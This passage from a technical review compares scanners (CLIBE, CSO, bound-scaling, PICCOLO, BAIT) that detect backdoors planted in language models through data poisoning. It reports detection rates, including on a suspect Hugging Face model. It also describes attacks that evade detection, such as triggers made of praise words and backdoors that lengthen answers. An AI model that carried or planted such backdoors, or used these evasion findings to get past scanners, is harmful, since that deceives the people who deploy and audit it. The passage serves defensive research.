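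A small example shows why a backdoor should make this easier. Suppose a model multiplies its weights w by a text vector x and outputs the target class when the result is positive. With w = (−0.2, 2) and x = (10, 0), the score is −2. A trigger that adds (0, 1.5) to x raises the score to 1. Changing the weights to (0.1, 2) gives the clean text the same score without a trigger, and this changes w by 15% of its length. A clean model isn't trained to respond to the second number in x, so its weights might be (−0.2, 0). It would need the same change of 0.3, but that is 150% of the length of its weights.

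The trigger is a small change to the text, so the backdoored model needs a large weight for it. The change that CLIBE has to make is also small relative to such weights. Zeng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple two-layer network and artificial data, but not for BERT.

For each pair of source class s and target class t, CLIBE works as follows:

1. It collects up to 500 texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to s. They come from a general collection such as WikiText, which is made of Wikipedia articles, so the defender needs no labelled examples.
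2. It takes up to 80 of these texts and adjusts three weight matrices in one attention layer until the model assigns them to t. A limit on the relative size of the changes stops it from simply breaking the model. The changed layer also affects only the first ten tokens of each text, since the search could otherwise memorise the 80 texts.
3. It runs the altered model on the remaining texts and computes the margin of t for each one, the same measure that MM-BD uses.
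4. It sorts the margins into intervals 0.5 wide and computes the entropy of the shares that fall into each interval, with the formula that ASCC applies to its weights.

The entropy is 0.69 if the margins are spread evenly over two intervals and 2.77 if they are spread evenly over 16. In a backdoored model, the weight changes should affect new texts much as they do the original 80, so the margins lie close together, giving a low entropy. CLIBE reports a backdoor if the entropy for any pair of classes is below 2.0, a threshold close to the value for a standard normal distribution. In one comparison, a model with a style backdoor had an entropy of 1.11 and a clean model had 2.89.

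Zeng and colleagues chose entropy over the average margin because an attacker could train the model to be less confident on triggered texts, as in the test with a loss floor. The margins would then be smaller but still close together. Because the threshold is fixed, a defender doesn't need a collection of clean models to set it, although the researchers used a few to choose the layer and the size of the permitted changes.

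### What CLIBE detected

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean models. The table shows how many of 40 backdoored BERT models CLIBE detected for each trigger and dataset, and then how many bound-scaling detected. Yelp contains reviews, and Jigsaw contains online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Trigger | SST-2 | Yelp | Jigsaw | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 40, 35 | 40, 36 | 36, 6 | 39, 17 |
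| Writing style | 40, 13 | 40, 17 | 38, 0 | 39, 6 |
| Sentence structure | 30, 3 | 36, 6 | 40, 0 | 34, 18 |

Bound-scaling was weak and erratic. On RoBERTa models with a style backdoor, it detected all 40 trained on SST-2 but only one of 40 trained on Yelp, although both are sentiment tasks. This would make sense if detection depends on whether the rewriting happens to leave telltale words behind. The image scanner MM-BD, which Zeng and colleagues adapted to text, never detected more than 14 of 40 models, partly because these tasks have too few classes for an outlier to stand out.

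CLIBE flagged between zero and four clean models in each set of 40. The researchers write that they used a different set for each kind of trigger. But the false-alarm rates are identical for all three triggers in all eight combinations of dataset and model type, so they probably reused the same 40 models for all three triggers in each combination. If so, CLIBE raised 11 false alarms among 320 clean models, or 3.4%.

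CLIBE had more difficulty detecting backdoors that work only on one source class. On AG News, it detected 46 of 48 such models with a style trigger, 36 with a machine-written continuation and 28 with a changed sentence structure. Bound-scaling detected 32, 18 and 24, respectively. When a model had two backdoors with different target classes, CLIBE still detected at least 32 of 36, because it needs only one suspicious pair and doesn't compare classes. CLIBE took 379 seconds to scan a two-class BERT model, while bound-scaling took 206.

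CLIBE can also help a word search that finds only part of a trigger. Zeng and colleagues put the words PICCOLO had rebuilt in front of each clean text, then applied the weight changes. For 40 models with long trigger phrases, this raised detections from 28 to 32. It made no difference for single-word triggers, since PICCOLO already detected 38 of 40.

CLIBE was also extended to models that generate text, where the backdoor makes the output toxic when the input mentions a certain name or phrase. For these models, it optimizes the weight changes to produce toxic output, as scored by a separate toxicity classifier. CLIBE detected between 80% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the type, with at most 5% false alarms. But the defender has to guess what kind of harmful output to look for.

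### Attempts to evade CLIBE

Zeng and colleagues also tested CLIBE against attackers who know how it works. In one attack, the attacker made the model's confidence vary from one triggered text to another, which should spread out the margins. CLIBE still detected more than 90% of these models when the trigger was a style or a machine-written continuation, and just over 70% when it was a sentence structure. In another attack, the attacker kept the pre-trained weights in the layer that CLIBE alters, and CLIBE detected 97% of the models. When the backdoor lay entirely in earlier layers, CLIBE detected all 20 models.

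Poisoning less data made the backdoor slightly harder to detect. With a machine-written continuation as the trigger on Jigsaw, CLIBE's detection rate was at least 90% when 4% of examples were poisoned and 80% when 1% were. The attack success rate at 1% was 85%, compared with 97% at the usual 10%.

These results are encouraging, but none of the attackers trained a model to withstand the weight changes, which would be the most direct way to evade the method. Zeng and colleagues also didn't vary the length of training, as Yan and colleagues did. In the small example above, CLIBE succeeds because the backdoored model has large weights for the trigger. A backdoor planted with minimal training might not have such large weights.

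Zeng and colleagues scanned 49 language models with more than 100 downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. CLIBE flagged three. Two had entropies of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few mistakes on triggered texts. At a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, one or two false alarms among 49 models would be normal.

The third was a BERT model for detecting toxic comments, with an entropy of 1.1 and more than 190,000 downloads in a month. It misclassified 96% of the test texts that had a machine-written continuation. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor and reported the model to Hugging Face, whose staff suggested discussing it on the site's forum. Without the training data, however, a scan can't distinguish a planted backdoor from a weakness the model learned by accident.

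## Class words and rare tokens: bound-scaling retested on larger language models

Shen and colleagues kept class words out of their search for sentiment triggers by adding a trusted clean model, which a buyer usually doesn't have. In June 2026, Li and colleagues published a scanner that tries to do the same using only clean examples. It adapts class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), which Yang and colleagues developed for images. For comparison, Li's group also ran bound-scaling (DBS) on newer and larger language models than Shen's group had used, and DBS performed badly.

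### Ignoring what a class normally looks like

A clean class can get a high score only from its own features, such as a dog's ears, while the target class of a backdoor can also get a high score from the trigger. If the search can't use a class's own features, only the target class should still score highly.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, which gives class k a score of w_k · y for an input y. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of w_k. Several common training methods make w_k a weighted sum of the class's training examples, and for the target class this sum includes examples with the trigger. CSO looks for the highest score among inputs at right angles to all of the class's clean examples y_i:

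$$l_k = \max_{y}\; w_k \cdot y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|y\| = 1,\;\; y \cdot y_i^{(k)} = 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

The result is zero for a clean class, because w_k consists entirely of the excluded examples. For the target class, it is the length of the part of the trigger's contribution that the clean examples can't reproduce.

Suppose the clean examples of class A lie along the first axis and A's weights are (5, 0, 0). The clean examples of class B lie along the second axis, but a trigger has added a component along the third, so B's weights are (0, 3, 2). Without the restriction, the highest scores are 5 for A and 3.6 for B, so a scanner would wrongly suspect A. With the restriction, the highest scores are 0 for A and 2 for B, so it would suspect B.

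Deep networks aren't this tidy, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict rule. For each class, the defender uses ten clean images to learn which internal features the network relies on to recognise that class. The search penalises candidate triggers whose features point in the same direction as these. It measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

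They added the penalty to several existing scanners and tested them on CIFAR-10 networks, with attackers who poisoned as few images as they could. Each figure covers 50 scans, five for each of ten networks:

| | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 82% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Slight warping | 90% | 88% | 26% | 54% |
| Clean-label attack | 30% | 76% | 0% | 4% |
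| Fewer colour levels | 0% | 36% | 0% | 18% |
| False alarms on clean networks | 14% | 4% | 28% | 30% |

The penalty raised most detection rates, but it reduced false alarms for only one of these two scanners, MM-BD. The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". MM-BD with CSO still detected at least 90% of these backdoors, but the equivalent attack on text was more successful.

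### Why the margin alone finds class words

Li and colleagues start from a margin, like MM-BD. For a candidate trigger z and a suspected target class t, they compute:

$$M_t(z) = E_{(x,\,s):\; s\neq t}\,\big[\,p(s \mid x, i, z) - p(t \mid x, i, z)\,\big]$$

Here E is the average over the defender's clean texts x whose correct class s isn't t, and p is the probability that the model gives to a class. The model's input is the text x, then an instruction i such as "What is the sentiment of the review?", then the candidate. The score is close to 1 if the model gives nearly all the probability to the correct class and close to −1 if it gives nearly all of it to the target class, so a low score means the candidate works.

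In the Flan-T5-small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", class words such as "Effective" scored better than "seriously". The search would also have named the wrong target class, because "bland" scored 0.064 for "negative", which is better than the 0.241 scored by the best single token for "positive", the real target.

Longer candidates made the comparison even less useful, because three class words are enough to bring the score close to its limit in both the backdoored and the clean model. In the backdoored model, the best three-token string scored −0.9990, while the real trigger scored −0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd. In the clean model, the best string scored −0.9967.

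The obvious remedy is a blacklist, but one made by having the backdoored model classify each token on its own would probably remove the trigger, because that model gave "seriously" alone a probability of at least 98% of being positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, made its blacklist with the original Flan-T5, before any fine-tuning. That blacklist removed about 3,000 tokens for each class but missed some foreign words with a positive meaning, such as the Romanian "sănătos" ("healthy").

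### A penalty on the direction of change

The 2026 method needs no list. It compares the change that a candidate makes inside the model with the difference between real texts of the two classes. Let φ be the vector at the last token in one of the model's internal layers. The method pairs every clean text x from another class with every clean text x′ from the target class, computes a cosine for each pair and takes the average:

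$$C_t(z) = E_{x,\,x'}\,\cos\big(\phi(x, i, z)-\phi(x, i),\;\; \phi(x', i)-\phi(x, i)\big)$$

The first vector is the candidate's effect on a negative review, and the second leads from that review to a genuinely positive one. Suppose φ had two numbers, with the negative review at (1, 1) and the positive one at (5, 1), so that the second vector is (4, 0). If "magnificent" moves the negative review to (4, 2), its effect is (3, 1) and the cosine is 0.95. If the trigger moves it to (1.3, 4), its effect is (0.3, 3) and the cosine is 0.10. Both may change the model's answer, but only "magnificent" does so by moving the review mainly towards the positive one.

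The search minimises the sum of the two scores:

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

With λ at 50, the rankings for the "Tell me seriously" model changed as follows:

| Token | Margin score M | Penalty C | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| proficient | 0.492 | 0.251 | 10 | 1,360 |
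| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The total is 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously". The penalty mostly determines this ranking, because M can differ by at most 2 between tokens, and a difference of 0.04 in C outweighs that.

The exact ranks can't all be right. "MUST" has a lower margin score and a lower penalty than "infectious", so it should rank higher at any value of λ, but the paper ranks it 170 places lower. The advantage of "seriously" over the class words is too large for this inconsistency to matter much.

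### Building the trigger one token at a time

Li and colleagues use J to search for a trigger separately for each suspected class:

1. They score every token in the vocabulary on its own and keep the 20 with the lowest J.
2. They extend each of these 20 with every token in every possible position, score the results and again keep the best 20.
3. They repeat this until another token improves the score by less than 5%.
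4. They average the margins of the five best strings.

The final decision uses only these margins, without the penalty. With five or more classes, the scanner applies the outlier test from MM-BD. With fewer, it flags the model when the target class leads by more than 0.9 on average, which for two classes means an average probability above 95%.

Because this search tests every token directly, it avoids both meaningless blends and UAT's reliance on a local slope. But the first token has to score well by itself. That presumably wouldn't happen with a backdoor like SOS, which an incomplete phrase doesn't activate. Li and colleagues didn't test a backdoor of this kind.

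They also describe a faster version, continuous CSO, that uses gradient descent to add one embedding at a time. It can detect a backdoor but can't identify the trigger, because the embeddings don't have to match real tokens.

Both versions need a value for λ and an internal layer. To choose these without other models, the defender makes twenty copies of the suspect model, fine-tunes ten on clean examples and plants a known backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in the other ten. The defender then picks the settings that best separate the two groups. This may go wrong if the suspect model already has a backdoor, because light fine-tuning on clean text often doesn't remove it. The "clean" copies would then still be backdoored, and settings that correctly flagged them would appear to raise false alarms.

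### Results on four language models

Li and colleagues tested Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned each model to classify SST-2 film reviews or Yahoo questions on seven topics. The trigger was "mb" or "Tell me seriously", planted with clean or dirty labels. They made ten backdoored models for each setting and ten clean models for each combination of model and task. A detection counted only if the scanner named the right target class.

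For Qwen3-4B on the seven topics, the number of models flagged out of ten was:

| Models | Discrete CSO (token by token) | Continuous CSO | DBS | PICCOLO | CLIBE | Margin without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, clean labels | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrase, dirty labels | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "mb", clean labels | 9 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "mb", dirty labels | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
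| No backdoor | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last column gives results for the same token-by-token search without the penalty, which flagged every clean model and never identified the right target class. The penalty's direction also matters. A version that measured the direction of positive texts from zero, rather than from the text being altered, detected 8 or 9 of the ten "mb" models but only 3 of the ten models with the phrase. It also flagged 5 clean models.

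Qwen3-4B on topics was not an unusual case for DBS. Adding up the results for all four models, at the higher of the poisoning rates tested, gives these totals:

| Scanner | Sentiment: backdoored models detected (of 160) | Sentiment: clean models flagged (of 40) | Topics: backdoored models detected (of 160) | Topics: clean models flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete CSO | 152 | 3 | 153 | 2 |
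| Continuous CSO | 142 | 4 | 139 | 6 |
| PICCOLO | 120 | 6 | 35 | 2 |
| DBS | 74 | 29 | 44 | 25 |
| CLIBE | 38 | 22 | 15 | 34 |

DBS was not much better than guessing on sentiment. It scored 74 of 160, but it also flagged 29 of the 40 clean models. Flagging backdoored models at that same rate and picking one of the two classes at random would have scored about 58. On topics, the same calculation gives about 14, so its 44 detections were well above chance, but it still missed nearly three-quarters of the backdoors.

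DBS's results also varied widely between models. On Flan-T5-large, it detected 31 of 40 sentiment backdoors but wrongly flagged 8 of 10 clean models. On the topic version of the same model, it wrongly flagged only one clean model but detected 9 of 40 backdoors.

### Rare tokens

On the Qwen3-4B topic models, DBS didn't recover the rare token "mb" from any of the 20 models that had it as a trigger, while discrete CSO recovered it from all 20. Across all eight combinations of model and task at the higher poisoning rate, DBS recovered "mb" from 18 of 160 models and discrete CSO from 158. DBS did this poorly even though "mb" ought to suit bound-scaling, since it is one token long, it has no connection with any class, and the search covers the whole vocabulary. For the three tokens of "Tell me seriously", DBS found 22 of 480 and discrete CSO found 451.

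The token-by-token search without the penalty helps to explain this. On the Qwen3-0.6B topic models, it recovered "mb" from all 20 models at the higher poisoning rate. The trigger's effect is therefore strong enough to find by testing every token, but gradient descent over a mix of tens of thousands of tokens doesn't reach it. On sentiment, the same search recovered "mb" from only 1 of 20 models, presumably because sentiment words outranked it. These figures may be unreliable, because the results for this search are identical in several of the paper's tables for different models and tasks, which looks like a copying error.

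On Qwen3-0.6B sentiment models, PICCOLO detected nine or ten of every ten backdoors triggered by the rare token "mb" and flagged no clean models. This is surprising because its word list doesn't contain "mb", so it couldn't have returned the trigger. Li and colleagues don't explain the result. The search may have found listed words that activate some of the same internal features as "mb", which PICCOLO's second test would then detect. On the Qwen3-4B topic models, however, PICCOLO detected none of the 20 with "mb".

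Li and colleagues also tried the input filter ONION. It caught "mb", which makes a sentence improbable, but missed "Tell me seriously", which doesn't.

### How fair was the retest to bound-scaling?

Li and colleagues, two of whom are also affiliated with Anomalee, a company in this field, ran all the competing scanners themselves. They rewrote the published programs to work with their models and changed some of the settings. They gave DBS 500 search steps instead of 200, so its poor results aren't due to a lack of search time.

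Shen and colleagues fitted a separate bound-scaling threshold for each task, using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. Li and colleagues report keeping every setting from the original program except the number of steps, and don't mention fitting a new threshold. A threshold suited to BERT-style models from TrojAI could easily be wrong for Qwen3, but a better one wouldn't have helped the search find "mb".

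Li's group almost certainly ran DBS without the auxiliary clean model, since they don't mention using one and their test assumes a defender with no clean model for the task. They also write that no work on earlier methods, including DBS, discusses the need to exclude class words, although their own 2025 paper had acknowledged that Shen and colleagues raise the issue in an appendix.

With the auxiliary model, DBS would probably have raised fewer false alarms on sentiment, and it might have found more triggers if class words had stopped the search. The retest therefore measures roughly what a buyer would get from running the published program on a modern language model without a clean one for comparison, rather than the best DBS can do. Yan and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues had also measured lower accuracy than Shen's group, although neither found anything like 54 false alarms on 80 clean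 models.

The figures for CLIBE are harder to accept. It flagged 56 of 80 clean models (70%) here, compared with about 3% in its original tests. The search became unstable on Qwen3, so Li and colleagues had to reduce the permitted weight changes to a quarter of the BERT setting. The scanner may not have worked properly after this change.

CSO's results also have limits. Discrete CSO flagged 5 of 80 clean models, and with a sample of this size the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The main tests used only two triggers, both fixed strings. Li and colleagues also illustrate the choice of the 0.9 threshold with ten models known to be clean and ten known to be backdoored, although the method is supposed to need no such models.

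### A trigger made of class words, and the cost of the search

CSO assumes that an attacker avoids class words. Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-0.6B sentiment models with triggers made of praise words. When the trigger was "magnificent", discrete CSO detected all ten models and continuous CSO detected eight. When it was "fabulous magnificent", both versions missed all ten, even though the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% and clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

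The researchers argue that this attack is easy to notice in other ways. The backdoor spread to other words of praise, such as "outstanding" and "delightful". When they added 20 such words to negative reviews one at a time, the median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The ONION filter also removed both trigger words, though it lowered accuracy by four points. But a buyer who relied on the scan would conclude that the model was clean and have no particular reason to install a filter.

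Discrete CSO is also very slow. On one graphics processor, scanning a two-class Qwen3-0.6B model took:

| Scanner | Minutes per model |
|---|---|
| DBS | 8 |
| CLIBE | 15 |
| Continuous CSO | 20 |
| PICCOLO | 60 |
| UAT | 75 |
| Discrete CSO | 1,400 |

The 1,400 minutes are more than 23 hours. For each class, building a three-token trigger takes about as long as 101 passes through the whole vocabulary, so at the same speed a model with seven classes would need more than three days. Continuous CSO is fast enough to run first, so the slower search can be reserved for the models it flags. Choosing λ adds nearly seven hours for each value tried, because the defender has to scan 20 altered copies at 20 minutes each.

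### Triggers that make answers longer

All of these scanners rely on a fixed list of possible answers. When a model writes freely, the defender doesn't know what output the attacker wants, but can guess the kind of harm and measure it. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for backdoors that lengthen a model's answers, which costs the user money because providers charge for each output token.

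They fine-tuned four models, with up to 12 billion weights, to write short or long summaries on request. In 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary, they added "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" to the request and supplied a long summary. Afterwards, the trigger made summaries of legal cases six to seven times as long, and summaries of news articles about twice as long. The long summaries were accurate, so a reader would have little reason to suspect anything.

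Another version of the attack used "Briefly" as the trigger instead of "Tersely". Other words for brevity also produced long answers, so ordinary users would set off the backdoor by asking for a short summary.

To find these triggers, Li and colleagues replaced the margin with ΔL(z), the average number of tokens by which a candidate z lengthens the answer, and kept the CSO penalty:

$$J(z) = \Delta L(z) - \lambda\, C(z)$$

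This time the search looks for the highest score. Words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" act as class words because they also lengthen a clean model's answers. In one model, adding the penalty to a ranking based on length alone moved "seriously" from 150th to 7th and "Expanded" from 1st to 100th.

The scanner detected at least 8 of 10 backdoored models in every setting and flagged 13 of 80 clean ones, compared with 66 without the penalty. It recovered 24 to 30 of every 30 tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously" and at least 14 of 20 tokens of "Briefly", a trigger that the search by length alone never found.

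The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 150 short and 150 long summaries with the rebuilt trigger added to the requests. After this, the attacker's real trigger made answers at most 14% longer. The researchers don't report the same fine-tuning without the rebuilt trigger, so some of this improvement may come from the clean summaries alone.

The thresholds are puzzling. On legal cases, the scanner flags a model if a candidate adds more than 220 tokens on average. Short summaries in this dataset average about 30 tokens, so an answer seven times as long would add only about 180. The search may have replaced the word "Tersely" in the request instead of adding to it, in which case the model could write long answers regardless of the candidate. For the smallest model, the full defence, including choosing settings, takes 30 to 44 hours on one graphics processor.

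### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that this is attractive because, when both are unknown, the loss fluctuates too much for the search to settle on either.

A backdoored model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger will often complete that sentence without the trigger once it is given the first word. BAIT uses this side effect of poisoning to detect backdoors. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the model gives the same continuation a high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT reports that continuation as the attacker's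 output.

The number of first tokens BAIT has to test is the size of the vocabulary, however long the trigger is, and it needs no access to the model's weights. Its developers tested it on three closed models that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They also tested it on backdoors that need two separate triggers at once, which would be very hard to find by searching for the triggers.

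*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives BAIT's average ROC-AUC as 0.98 over 153 models and six kinds of attack, compared with about 0.61 for competing methods. Those methods were at a disadvantage because BAIT's developers had to adapt them to search for a trigger and an output together.

BAIT can't replace a classifier scan, because a model that answers with the single token "positive" gives it no continuation to recognise. BAIT also needs the attacker's output to be a fixed text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested it on models with a backdoor that activates when the input is 90 tokens or longer. BAIT raised no false alarms on the clean models, but in the backdoored ones it found either nothing or an unrelated string. It would presumably also miss backdoors that lengthen summaries, because their output differs for every document.
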